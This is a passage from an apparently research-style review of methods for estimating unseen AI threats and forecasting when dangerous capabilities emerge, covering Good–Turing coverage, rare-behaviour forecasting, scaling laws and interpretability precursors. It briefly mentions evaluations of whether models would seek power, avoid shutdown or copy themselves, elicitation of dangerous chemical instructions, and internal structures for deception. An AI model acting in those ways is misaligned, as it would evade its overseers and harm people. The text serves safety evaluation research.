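The 6% is a share of future findings, not the number of missing kinds. It could come from one kind that the testers were unlucky not to see or from a thousand very rare ones. It also doesn't measure severity. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas think frequency is the right measure for a company releasing software, because one bug on the sign-in screen affects more people than ten in an obscure menu. But a threat that turns up once in 10,000 findings could kill people. Evaluators could weight each kind by the harm it would do, but they cannot choose a weight for a kind they have not seen.

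### Why threats are harder to count than bugs

The estimate has worked best in fuzzing, which tests software by automatically feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. *STADS* (2018) used it to decide when to stop testing. In one run, the estimated chance that the next input would discover something new fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after a day. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) explains that the chance of the next test revealing a bug cannot exceed the chance of it reaching new code. A computer can record which code a test has reached, but nobody has a comparable way to track which of a language model's abilities have been tested.

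Fuzzing inputs can also be independent and random, while people looking for threats tend to think alike. If all 200 findings came from testers who had read the same list of published attacks, each kind would probably appear many times and none exactly once, so the estimate would be zero. The evaluators would conclude that their list of threats was complete, even though the repeated findings could be due to the testers' shared reading.

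Testers also follow up whatever looks promising instead of choosing at random. Some fuzzing programs do the same by changing inputs that have already reached new code. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* found that the usual estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the remaining risk when fuzzing works this way. Someone who relied on them might have to run the test orders of magnitude longer to reduce the risk to the level they thought they had reached. Estimates based on human testing seem likely to have a similar bias, but its size can't be calculated from I.J. Good's formula alone.

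Even a random sample only describes the population it came from. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that user reports of software bugs can show how many users will meet a new bug, whereas a fuzzer's results show only how often the fuzzer will find one. Similarly, findings from hired testers show how often another hired tester would discover a new kind of threat. A hostile intelligence agency would search differently, and a misaligned model might too. An estimate based on testers' findings is therefore more useful for assessing misuse by ordinary criminals, whom testers can imitate fairly well, than for assessing autonomy risk.

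Testers may also stop reporting what they find. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* uses the term "silence-induced false stability" for cases where discoveries appear to run out because people have become less candid. This could make the statistics look very good at a company that reacts badly to awkward findings.

The estimate also depends on how evaluators define a "kind". They could count all fraudulent emails as one kind, or count fake invoices, fake job offers and fake messages from a boss separately. Of the 200 findings, 12 might be the only one of their kind under the broad definition and 90 under the narrow one, which would raise the estimate from 6% to 45%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, saw the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors. They sorted the recordings into 14 activities, then divided these by sensor angle and movement intensity, which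 gave 78 categories and a larger share with too little data. With even finer categories, about 95% of the data fell into categories with fewer than five recordings.

Broad categories can make a list look complete. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) sorted about 170 analyses of software vulnerabilities and treated a set of categories as complete if the Good–Turing coverage was above 95% and the estimated number of missing categories was below one. Several sets passed. This is good evidence that another vulnerability of the same sort would fit an existing category, but much weaker evidence that the categories would cover a new type of attacker.

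The most serious problem for forecasting is that a new model changes what there is to find. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare some bugs to closed doors, because the program crashes there and nobody can reach the bugs behind them until a developer fixes the first one. They show that an estimate for the current version is still valid, since no more users could reach the hidden bugs than reach the bug in front of them. But they describe the estimate as a snapshot and claim nothing about how one estimate relates to the next. A more capable model makes many hidden threats reachable at once. If today's model cannot work on its own for a week, no sample of its behaviour, however large, will contain the threats that take a week of work. The Good–Turing estimate for today's model could be close to zero and correct, and still not help predict the threats from next year's model.

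### Counting what language models know

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) also applied these statistics to language models in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They tried to estimate how many mathematical theorems and human diseases a model knows, including those it never mentions. For theorems, they asked each model 30,000 times to name 20. They then checked the answers against sources such as Wikipedia, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem appeared.

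They then estimated how many more theorems would appear if they asked t times as many questions again. Write n₁ for the number of theorems that appeared once, n₂ for those that appeared twice, and so on. The classical estimate is

t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …

When t = 1, which means asking as many questions again, the sum is n₁ − n₂ + n₃ and so on. When t = 100, the weights are 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000, with alternating signs, so a tiny change in the counts can completely change the result. Li and colleagues used a smoothed version that shrinks the later weights and ignores theorems that appeared more than a few times.

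GPT-4o named 702 of the estimated 1,189 theorems it knows. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo named more, 868, but its estimated total was lower, at 1,064. The overall conclusion was that models typically express only 20–50% of what they know.

In tests, the method accurately predicted hidden parts of the data from the rest. But it predicted at most three times as much data as it had used, while the headline results extrapolate to 100 times as much. The totals also changed with the wording of the prompt and the settings that control how varied the answers are.

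Some of the totals are hard to believe. The estimate was 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1,331 for a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The small model is very unlikely to have known over six times as many. More plausibly, Claude kept naming the same famous theorems, so the method measured how varied its answers were. This is the elicitation problem again, since a better prompt might have drawn out many more theorems. Similarly, *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026), which applied such estimators to the brands and websites that models mention, notes that the results depend on the number of calls, how the model is set up and how the answers are extracted.

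Theorems are also unusually easy to count, since they have names and reference works list them. Li and colleagues say that even proof techniques would be much harder to count, because a computer cannot easily tell which ones a proof uses. Ways of causing harm are at least as hard to tell apart and check.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

A developer might test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions, so behaviour that never appeared in the test can appear every day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such behaviour from the small test.

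Their method relies on the elicitation probability, the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour. If a model complies with a request for a dangerous recipe about once in 100 attempts, that query has an elicitation probability of about 1%. Evaluators who check only one answer would probably record it as safe. Repeating each query a few times does not help much. A query with a 2% failure rate has about a 90% chance of passing five attempts, but only about a 5% chance of passing 150. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) therefore treats queries that pass five times as unresolved and tries to predict which ones are worth testing many more times.

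Jones and colleagues found that the most dangerous queries follow a regular pattern. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Then, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C·n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. This means that a plot of −log(−log Q) against log n is a straight line. They fitted the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

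Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.3%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The formula then predicts that one in 100,000 will reach about 5.5%. The developer has never seen such a query, but should expect to encounter one soon after release.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using requests for instructions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For some other measures of risk, they made predictions for deployments of up to 500,000 queries. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 86% when they predicted from 900 queries to 90,000.

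The forecasts' average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. In many of these cases, the forecast and actual probabilities were both tiny, so even a large ratio between them may not matter in practice. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a log-normal distribution, so they tended to err on the side of caution.

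Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one specific sentence, because calculating that takes little compute. In a smaller but more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Haiku write full answers and checked whether they contained a key word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The method also did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, although a model's answers may differ from its actions.

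This forecasting method has measured accuracy and gives a rough date. A developer who knows how many queries users send each day can estimate how long a rare behaviour will probably take to appear. But the method needs a named behaviour, since somebody has to decide what counts as an instance before measuring its probability. It also needs an existing model, and its forecasts do not carry over to that model's successor, which will have different elicitation probabilities. The method assumes that users will send the same sort of queries as the evaluators did. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and they did not test how accurate the forecasts are when that happens.

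### The chance of missing a dangerous model

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, took a theoretical approach to missed dangers. They asked how likely a set of tests is to notice that models have crossed a danger threshold. Their model assumes that:

- all dangers lie on a single scale of severity, and each test targets some point on it;
- evaluators know how sensitive their tests are at each point;
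- a test for a danger beyond the model's true level always comes back negative, so there are no false alarms;
- evaluators take the most severe danger they detect as their estimate of how dangerous the model is.

If the threshold is at y\* and the model's true level is y, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y,

where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. What counts is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level. Tests below the threshold cannot help, because passing them doesn't show that a model has crossed it.

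The illustrations use a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, the chance that evaluators still have not detected the crossing when models reach level 10 is exp(−2.5), or about 8%. If the evaluators run out of money for harder tests and sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, the chance rises to about 40%. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested region, the chance exceeds 80%. These numbers are invented, but they support the sensible recommendation that evaluators spend some of their budget testing for dangers well beyond what current models can do, instead of only for the next small step.

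Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They considered applying the model to real tests by METR and Apollo Research, another group that evaluates AI models, but found it hard to infer the sensitivities from the published results.

For unlisted threats, the single scale is the biggest problem. A hacking test does not detect the ability to design toxins, yet the single scale implies that a good test for one severe danger will also detect any other danger of similar severity. If each threat had its own scale, the sensitivity for an unlisted one would be zero at every level, and the formula would give a 100% chance of missing it.

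The model also cannot predict when the threshold will be crossed. It can give the expected delay between the crossing and its detection, which in the simplest illustration is 0.5 steps of AI progress with good tests and 1.5 steps with weaker ones. But to calculate these delays, Bova and colleagues had to assume that danger rises by one unit per step. Anyone using the model for a real forecast would have to find out how fast danger actually rises, which is what they wanted to predict.

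### How a search can help with dates

Testers can also use the Good–Turing estimate to predict when they will next find a new kind of threat. If each finding has a 6% chance of being new and they report ten findings a month, they should find one in a little under two months. This prediction covers only what the current model can already do, so it can't tell them when a future model will become able to do something new.

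A search can contribute more to forecasting once it finds a threat, because evaluators can then write a test for that threat and run it on older models as well as the latest one. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they gave all 1,330 of GPT-4o's tasks to Llama3-8B, a weaker model, and compared the scores. With enough older models, evaluators could reconstruct how an ability grew before anyone thought to measure it, instead of waiting several years for a trend. The older models must still be available and able to do at least part of the task, since evaluators can't extrapolate a trend from scores that are all zero.

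Hazard analysis, outside testers and automated exploration can all reduce the number of threats that nobody has found, and statistical estimates can sometimes indicate that many remain. These methods hardly help predict when a model will be able to exploit the remaining threats, because none of them measures how abilities grow from one model to the next.

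## Experiments that predict abilities from the scale of training

Researchers can study how abilities grow by training a series of models that differ mainly in scale and checking whether the small models' results predict those of the large ones. This works well for training loss but much less well for scores on particular tests.

### What a loss curve can predict

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text by giving each possible token a probability. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

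The loss falls smoothly as developers use more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula for this, which in simpler notation is

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the other constants to small models. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is never fully predictable. If developers split their training compute, C, well between N and D, the rest of the loss is proportional to C^(−γ). With γ = 0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the rest of the loss by about a fifth. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the influence of these laws to the fact that they hold over many orders of magnitude, so a developer can use cheap models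 to predict the loss of a very expensive one.

Even the loss takes some care to predict. Lourie and colleagues used models of 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each scale, they could not see a scaling law. With 256, they got an accurate one, though they warn that small errors still compound when researchers extrapolate.

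A developer who knows the next model's loss still doesn't know what the model will be able to do, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a million depends on some dangerous skill, and a model that acquires the skill cuts its loss on those tokens from 5 to 0. The overall loss falls by only 0.000005, too little to notice on the loss curve. To predict when the skill will appear, the developer would need to know what loss it requires and when somebody will train a model that reaches that loss. The experiments in this section address only the required loss.

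### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which test scores stayed near chance over a wide range of scales and then rose sharply. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much. The paper called such abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

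GPT-3's developers misjudged why it did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They suggested that the model's design might be the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance without their proposed design changes, using roughly eight times as much compute.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument: a score that gives credit only for an exactly correct answer can jump while the probability of each correct token improves smoothly. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of them must be right, and mistakes are independent. The chance of completing the task is then the accuracy per step, raised to the tenth power:

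| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

An evaluator who gave the weakest of these models 100 such tasks would have about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, but would see steady progress if they scored single steps instead. This is encouraging for forecasting, provided that someone can break the task into steps and score each one. The jump in success on the whole task still matters for safety, because an attacker who gets only nine of ten steps right does not take over the network.

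Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six of their emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell while the scores stayed flat, but they could not use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. Scores on some tasks also jump even when answers can earn partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, mentions modular arithmetic and French–English translation as examples.

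Chance also affects when an ability appears as models grow. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add long numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, which determine settings such as a model's starting values. With some seeds, performance improved steadily as the models grew, and with others it jumped. At many sizes, the models split into those that had learned to add and those that hadn't, even when the researchers measured loss instead of exact answers. The share that had learned rose gradually with model size.

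Zhao and colleagues then partly reset a language model with 0.5 billion parameters 80 times, each time retraining it on a mixture that included some exam questions. Some copies scored almost nothing because they could not follow the multiple-choice format, while others did at least as well as guessing. All copies of a model three times as large could follow the format. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found something similar with ten training runs at each of five sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat a sequence, but every model with 160 million parameters or more did.

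If large models behave the same way, a forecast can at best give the probability that a model of a certain size will have an ability. A developer usually trains only one model at the largest scale, and if that model lacks the ability, another training run of the same size might still produce it. It is unclear how much this variation between runs matters for the largest models, since hardly anyone can afford to train one many times.

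### How wrong answers spoil a forecast

Schaeffer returned to the subject a year later with a different team. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice tests. They followed what happens to a model's answer on its way to becoming a score:

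1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
2. Convert it back into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the answers on offer, so that only these compete.
4. Mark the question right if the correct answer has the highest probability.

The researchers then measured how strongly each quantity correlated with training compute on each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the probability was calculated relative to the other answer choices, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced the correlations further.

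Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from scale because they depend on how a model spreads probability over the wrong answers. A model that gives the correct one of four answers a probability of 40% gets the question right if it splits the rest evenly, with 20% on each wrong answer, but gets it wrong if it puts 50% on one of them. A forecaster therefore has to predict how probability moves between the wrong answers as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability on wrong answers can vary by many orders of magnitude for the same probability on the correct one, and these fluctuations do not cancel out over a whole test. Using a smoother measure, the Brier score, did not solve the problem either, which suggests that replacing a crude score with a smooth one is not enough.

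This explanation does not carry over directly to hacking or weapon design, because an attacker does not choose from four listed answers. But a model attacking a network still has to choose a good next move over plausible bad ones, and more training could change how likely it is to choose the bad ones.

### Forecasting one score from others

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoided the cost of training new models by collecting the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests, including tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. A single measure of general ability accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in these scores, and three measures together for about 97%. Within each family, general ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

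Their forecast takes a weighted sum of the three measures and uses an S-shaped curve to turn it into a score on a harder test. They fitted the weights on 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² operations and tested the forecast on 30 stronger ones. For four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, the method predicted the rise in scores much better than training compute did. It also predicted GPT-4's performance on two sets of agent tasks, using data only from clearly weaker models.

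Ruan and colleagues went further than most by publishing their fitted curves in May 2024 and testing them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the predictions for the emergent tasks held up. This is better evidence than a good fit to old data, because nobody could adjust the curves after seeing the results.

However, the method requires the new model's own scores on the standard tests, so evaluators can use it only once the model exists. It could save them an expensive test, but it can't predict abilities before training. For that, evaluators would first have to predict the standard scores from compute, and Ruan and colleagues found that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. Fitting the curve also requires data from models that do at least slightly better than chance on the harder test.

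### Fine-tuning small models to see further ahead

If every existing model scores at chance on a task, there is no trend to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got some information anyway by fine-tuning models, which means training them a little further on examples of the task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a higher loss, and so at a smaller scale, than models that only see a few examples in their prompt. The more fine-tuning examples the researchers used, the smaller the scale at which success began.

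They describe the loss at which a model starts to beat chance as

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + c

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and c are constants. They fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data, fit the constants, and then extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which ordinary models should start to succeed.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve on versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training, then checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used four tests: a broad exam, maths word problems, common-sense questions and judgements of grammar. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss. To see how early they could have made these predictions, they left out the strongest of the small models. On the broad exam and the maths problems, the forecasts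 still worked with about a quarter of the compute that the first successful model had needed. On the other two tests, they needed about half.

If effective compute grows ten- to thirtyfold a year, a factor of four gives five to seven months of warning, and a factor of two gives about three. An error of 0.1 in loss could also matter a lot for large models, because their loss falls slowly. Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which every Llama 2 model scored below 0.2%. They predicted that models of this kind would start to succeed at a loss 0.15 lower than that of the largest one, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model of that size to test the prediction.

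They acknowledge that their method falls far short of the thousandfold extrapolation that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, but OpenAI's extrapolation was for tasks that smaller models could already partly do. They also expect fine-tuning to work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

### When forecasts of test scores fail

The strongest recent evidence against these forecasts comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho's *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores jumped, got worse with scale, went up and down, were very noisy or showed no trend.

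Small changes in method could also change the result. Scores on a common-sense test followed a clear trend in one study but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other details. Measuring the loss on different text could even reverse which of two training datasets seemed better for a task.

The 39% is the share of tasks in one collection where the score followed a simple function of the loss, not a general success rate for forecasts. Some of the failures might disappear with better methods, as Lourie and colleagues say.

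Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion at Apple. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted scores directly from compute, without using the loss:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the score, adjusted for guessing where the test is multiple choice, and A and α are constants for each test. For example, if a model scored 20% and α were 0.2, ten times the compute would raise the score to 36%. The researchers fitted the constants on models trained with less compute, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. On twelve popular tests, the average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on maths word problems. Predicting the loss first and then the score gave errors about three times as large,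 because mistakes in the first step added to those in the second.

These two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, which leaves out the flat stretch before a jump. They state that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain scale, which differs between tasks, and that it depends on the mix of training data. When they trained on ordinary web text alone, scores on code and maths fell to about chance. A forecast based on models trained without genomic data could therefore miss the biological abilities of Barnett and Thiergart's imagined model, which also learns from such data.

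Other researchers have looked for predictive signals in models still too weak to score above chance. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models with at most 1 billion parameters predicted the important steps in worked solutions by much stronger models. These measurements correlated strongly with the reasoning scores of models with up to 32 billion parameters.

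Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, extended this idea by combining 80 measures of how closely a model follows an expert's solution. Such measures can be useful because a model may recognise the right next step well before it can find that step alone. They used the combined measures to rank 18 models on hard reasoning tests that had played no part in choosing the weight of each measure. The rank correlation with the models' actual scores averaged 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss and 0.33 for the method of Koh and colleagues, which had done well in its own experiments on a different problem. Patel and colleagues also roughly halved the error of forecasts within a single training run, but they have not tested whether these extrapolations hold across model sizes or for agents.

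Most of these forecasts cover only the main phase of training, and developers do much more to a model before release. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training to follow instructions and match people's preferences can change scores substantially, even when the compute used in the main phase stays the same. A developer could therefore accurately predict a model's scores at the end of the main phase and still be surprised by the version it releases. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of test scores as a challenge, which seems right. Forecasts can be accurate to within a few points over a modest increase in scale when small models already do part of the task and the training recipe stays the same. Dangerous capabilities are often a concern because one of these conditions doesn't hold.

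### Abilities that nobody has tested

All of these methods need something specific to the ability they predict:

| Method | What forecasters need for each ability |
|---|---|
| Observational laws (Ruan and colleagues) | A test, and some models that do slightly better than chance on it |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | A test, and examples to train on |
| Direct law from compute (Krajewski and colleagues) | A test, and models that score clearly above chance |
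| Reading expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | Solved examples of the task |

For an unlisted threat, evaluators have none of these. They also can't apply the curve for a known ability, such as hacking, to an unnamed one. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the constants researchers fit for one model and test do not carry over to others.

A forecast of general ability might still help. One measure of general ability accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Ruan and colleagues' data, so an ability that nobody has thought of would probably improve along with it. But evaluators would not know how much general ability a model needs to exploit the threat. That figure also applies only to the tests that Ruan and colleagues chose, none of which covers anything like reading genetic code. A model could get much better at reading genetic code while its general score barely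 changed.

A developer could also use loss to argue that a new model has no new dangerous abilities, including ones nobody has identified. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even if they differ in size and design. If a developer trains a new model on the same data as one that people have used widely for years, and the new model's loss is no lower, it should have no dangerous ability that the old one lacked.

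This argument could spare developers a new search for threats in some models, but it is least useful for the most advanced ones, which developers build to reach a lower loss. It also doesn't cover later training or new tools. Patel and colleagues cite evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ sharply in ability, so the condition about data may be essential. And years of use would not show that the old model was safe unless people had already drawn out most of what it could do.

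The experiments become more useful once a search has found a new threat. Even if every existing model scores zero on a test for it, fine-tuning may reveal how close they are to succeeding. Snell and colleagues often got useful results from a few hundred examples. Evaluators would have to collect such examples for the new threat, which could itself be dangerous. There may be no examples to collect if nobody has carried out that kind of attack.

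## Experiments that look for warning signs inside the network

A model's test score can stay at zero while the parts it will need for the task are forming inside it. Some researchers therefore save copies of a model during training, known as checkpoints, and examine how its internal structure develops, an approach called developmental interpretability. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) hopes this approach could provide an early warning. For example, if researchers could identify the structures a model uses to deceive people, they could watch for them during training.

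### The induction head and its precursor

The best-studied example is a small circuit that continues repeated patterns. Language models contain many attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a type called the induction head. If a text mentions "Marta Kowalczyk" and later "Marta" again, an induction head finds what came after the first "Marta" and makes "Kowalczyk" more likely to come next. It does this even for random pairs of tokens, so the pair cannot simply have been memorized in training.

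The circuit needs two heads in different layers. First, a previous-token head labels each token with the one before it. The induction head then finds the token labelled "came after Marta" and copies it. The previous-token head is a natural precursor because the induction head uses its output.

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models and found that induction heads formed abruptly early in training, just as the models suddenly got much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models showed no such jump, but they gained the ability when the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could form induction heads. This is strong evidence that induction heads produce the ability in small models, but the evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

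In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described delayed generalisation, or "grokking", in small models learning modular arithmetic. The models memorised their training examples, failed on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly got them right. Neel Nanda and colleagues later worked out the algorithm that such a model ends up using and measured how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. They found that the algorithm had developed gradually while the test score stayed flat.

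Others have divided the training of a language model into stages, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five. The model first learns common pairs of tokens, then longer sequences. Next, previous-token heads begin to form, followed by induction heads. The researchers who identified the fifth stage could tell that it was distinct, but not what mainly changed in it.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite similar findings for grammar and factual recall, where the relevant attention patterns formed before the models' performance improved. But they warn that nearly all such evidence is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, then trace it back through saved checkpoints. This method can't show how often the same sign appears in models that never gain the ability.

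### Howe's forecasts

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), independent researcher Gunner Levi Howe tested whether previous-token heads could be used to predict when induction would appear. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language with repeated passages, varying only the random seed. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider had already found a formula that uses batch size and context size to predict when induction heads form, in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), but it gives the same answer for all 30 models because they share those settings.

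Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on the same language without repetition, and five had only one layer. Any alarm in these blocked runs was false. To prevent adjustments after the fact, Howe published time-stamped rules and predictions before producing the data they applied to. The alarm went off when a measure of previous-token attention reached 0.10. The ability counted as present when the model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 units of loss, meaning it gave the right token roughly seven times the probability.

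The models gained the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. The alarms went off in almost exactly the order in which the models gained it, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median alarm came 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training up to that point. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the models equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, when the jump was already under way. A high correlation is therefore little evidence that a warning comes early enough to use.

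Howe used half of the models to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, which then contained the true date for all 15 of the others. The dates for all 30 models spanned 1,750 steps, so the alarm narrowed the range to about a sixth. The same rule, unchanged, was correct for all 10 new models with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and for 9 out of 10 trained on a different language. The intervals were meant to contain the true date 90% of the time. There were no false alarms in these tests or in the original blocked runs.

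### When the precursor forms for another reason

The lack of false alarms turned out to depend on the language. In the first language, each token depended only on the token just before it, so previous-token heads didn't help a model unless passages repeated. The heads never formed in the blocked runs without repetition, although Howe had predicted that they would.

Howe therefore designed a "trap" language in which the next token also depended on the token before the current one. This made previous-token heads useful to every model, whether or not it could learn induction. The original alarm went off in all ten blocked runs.

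Adding a second signal solved the problem. Howe had also fixed this combined rule in advance. It raised the alarm only when a previous-token head and a slight improvement on repeated text appeared at the same checkpoint. The rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten models that could learn induction, the alarms came in exactly the order in which the models learned it, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The improvement on repeated text alone would have triggered premature alarms in two of those ten models.

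The trap result matters because a precursor can form for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to predict. A structure that tracks what different people know could help a model deceive someone, but it would also help the model write a detective story. Ordinary text resembles the trap language more than the first language, because it gives models many uses for the previous token. The repair also helps little with unlisted threats, because its second signal comes from a test of the ability itself.

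Across all the experiments, the combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. Even if those runs were independent and representative, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a developer who monitors hundreds of precursors could get many false alarms.

### How much warning the signal gives

The 975-step lead did not hold under all conditions. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, made the gap about 2.3 times as long, and so did halving the batch size. But across 80 runs, the alarm consistently came about 84% of the way to the ability, so

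time of ability ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

Howe noticed this ratio only after seeing the data, then fixed an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time before testing it on five new runs. The ability appeared within that interval in all five. If the same rule held for a large model and the alarm went off on day 50 of training, the developer could expect the ability to appear between about day 56 and day 68. Nobody knows why the ratio has this value or whether it applies to other abilities.

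An ability that appears early in training would leave much less warning time. Howe also examined public checkpoints from three families of models and found that the precursor appeared before the ability in all of them. In the Pythia models, induction had appeared by about 2.1 billion of roughly 300 billion training tokens. In a 100-day run, even an alarm at the very start would have come less than 17 hours before the ability appeared. All five Pythia models gained the ability at the same checkpoint, so Howe could not use them to test whether the method predicts differences between individual runs.

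This is one author's work on one ability, and the forecasting experiments used very small models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. Howe kept the advance predictions in a personal public repository instead of registering them with a third party. The paper lists eleven failures, including wrong predictions, so selective reporting is less of a worry. The results are still much better evidence than a pattern found in hindsight, and it would be worth having another group repeat the experiments on larger models.

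### Evidence from larger models

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three public models with about 1 billion active parameters through ten checkpoints each, measuring how varied the output of individual attention heads was. In all ten induction heads that Xu sampled from the finished models, this measure had risen before or as the head started doing induction. In one Pythia head, it jumped at 0.5 billion tokens, while clear induction appeared only at the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint. However, Xu had no blocked runs, so the study couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate. The measure also rises when heads specialise in other things, so a rise doesn't by itself show that induction is forming.

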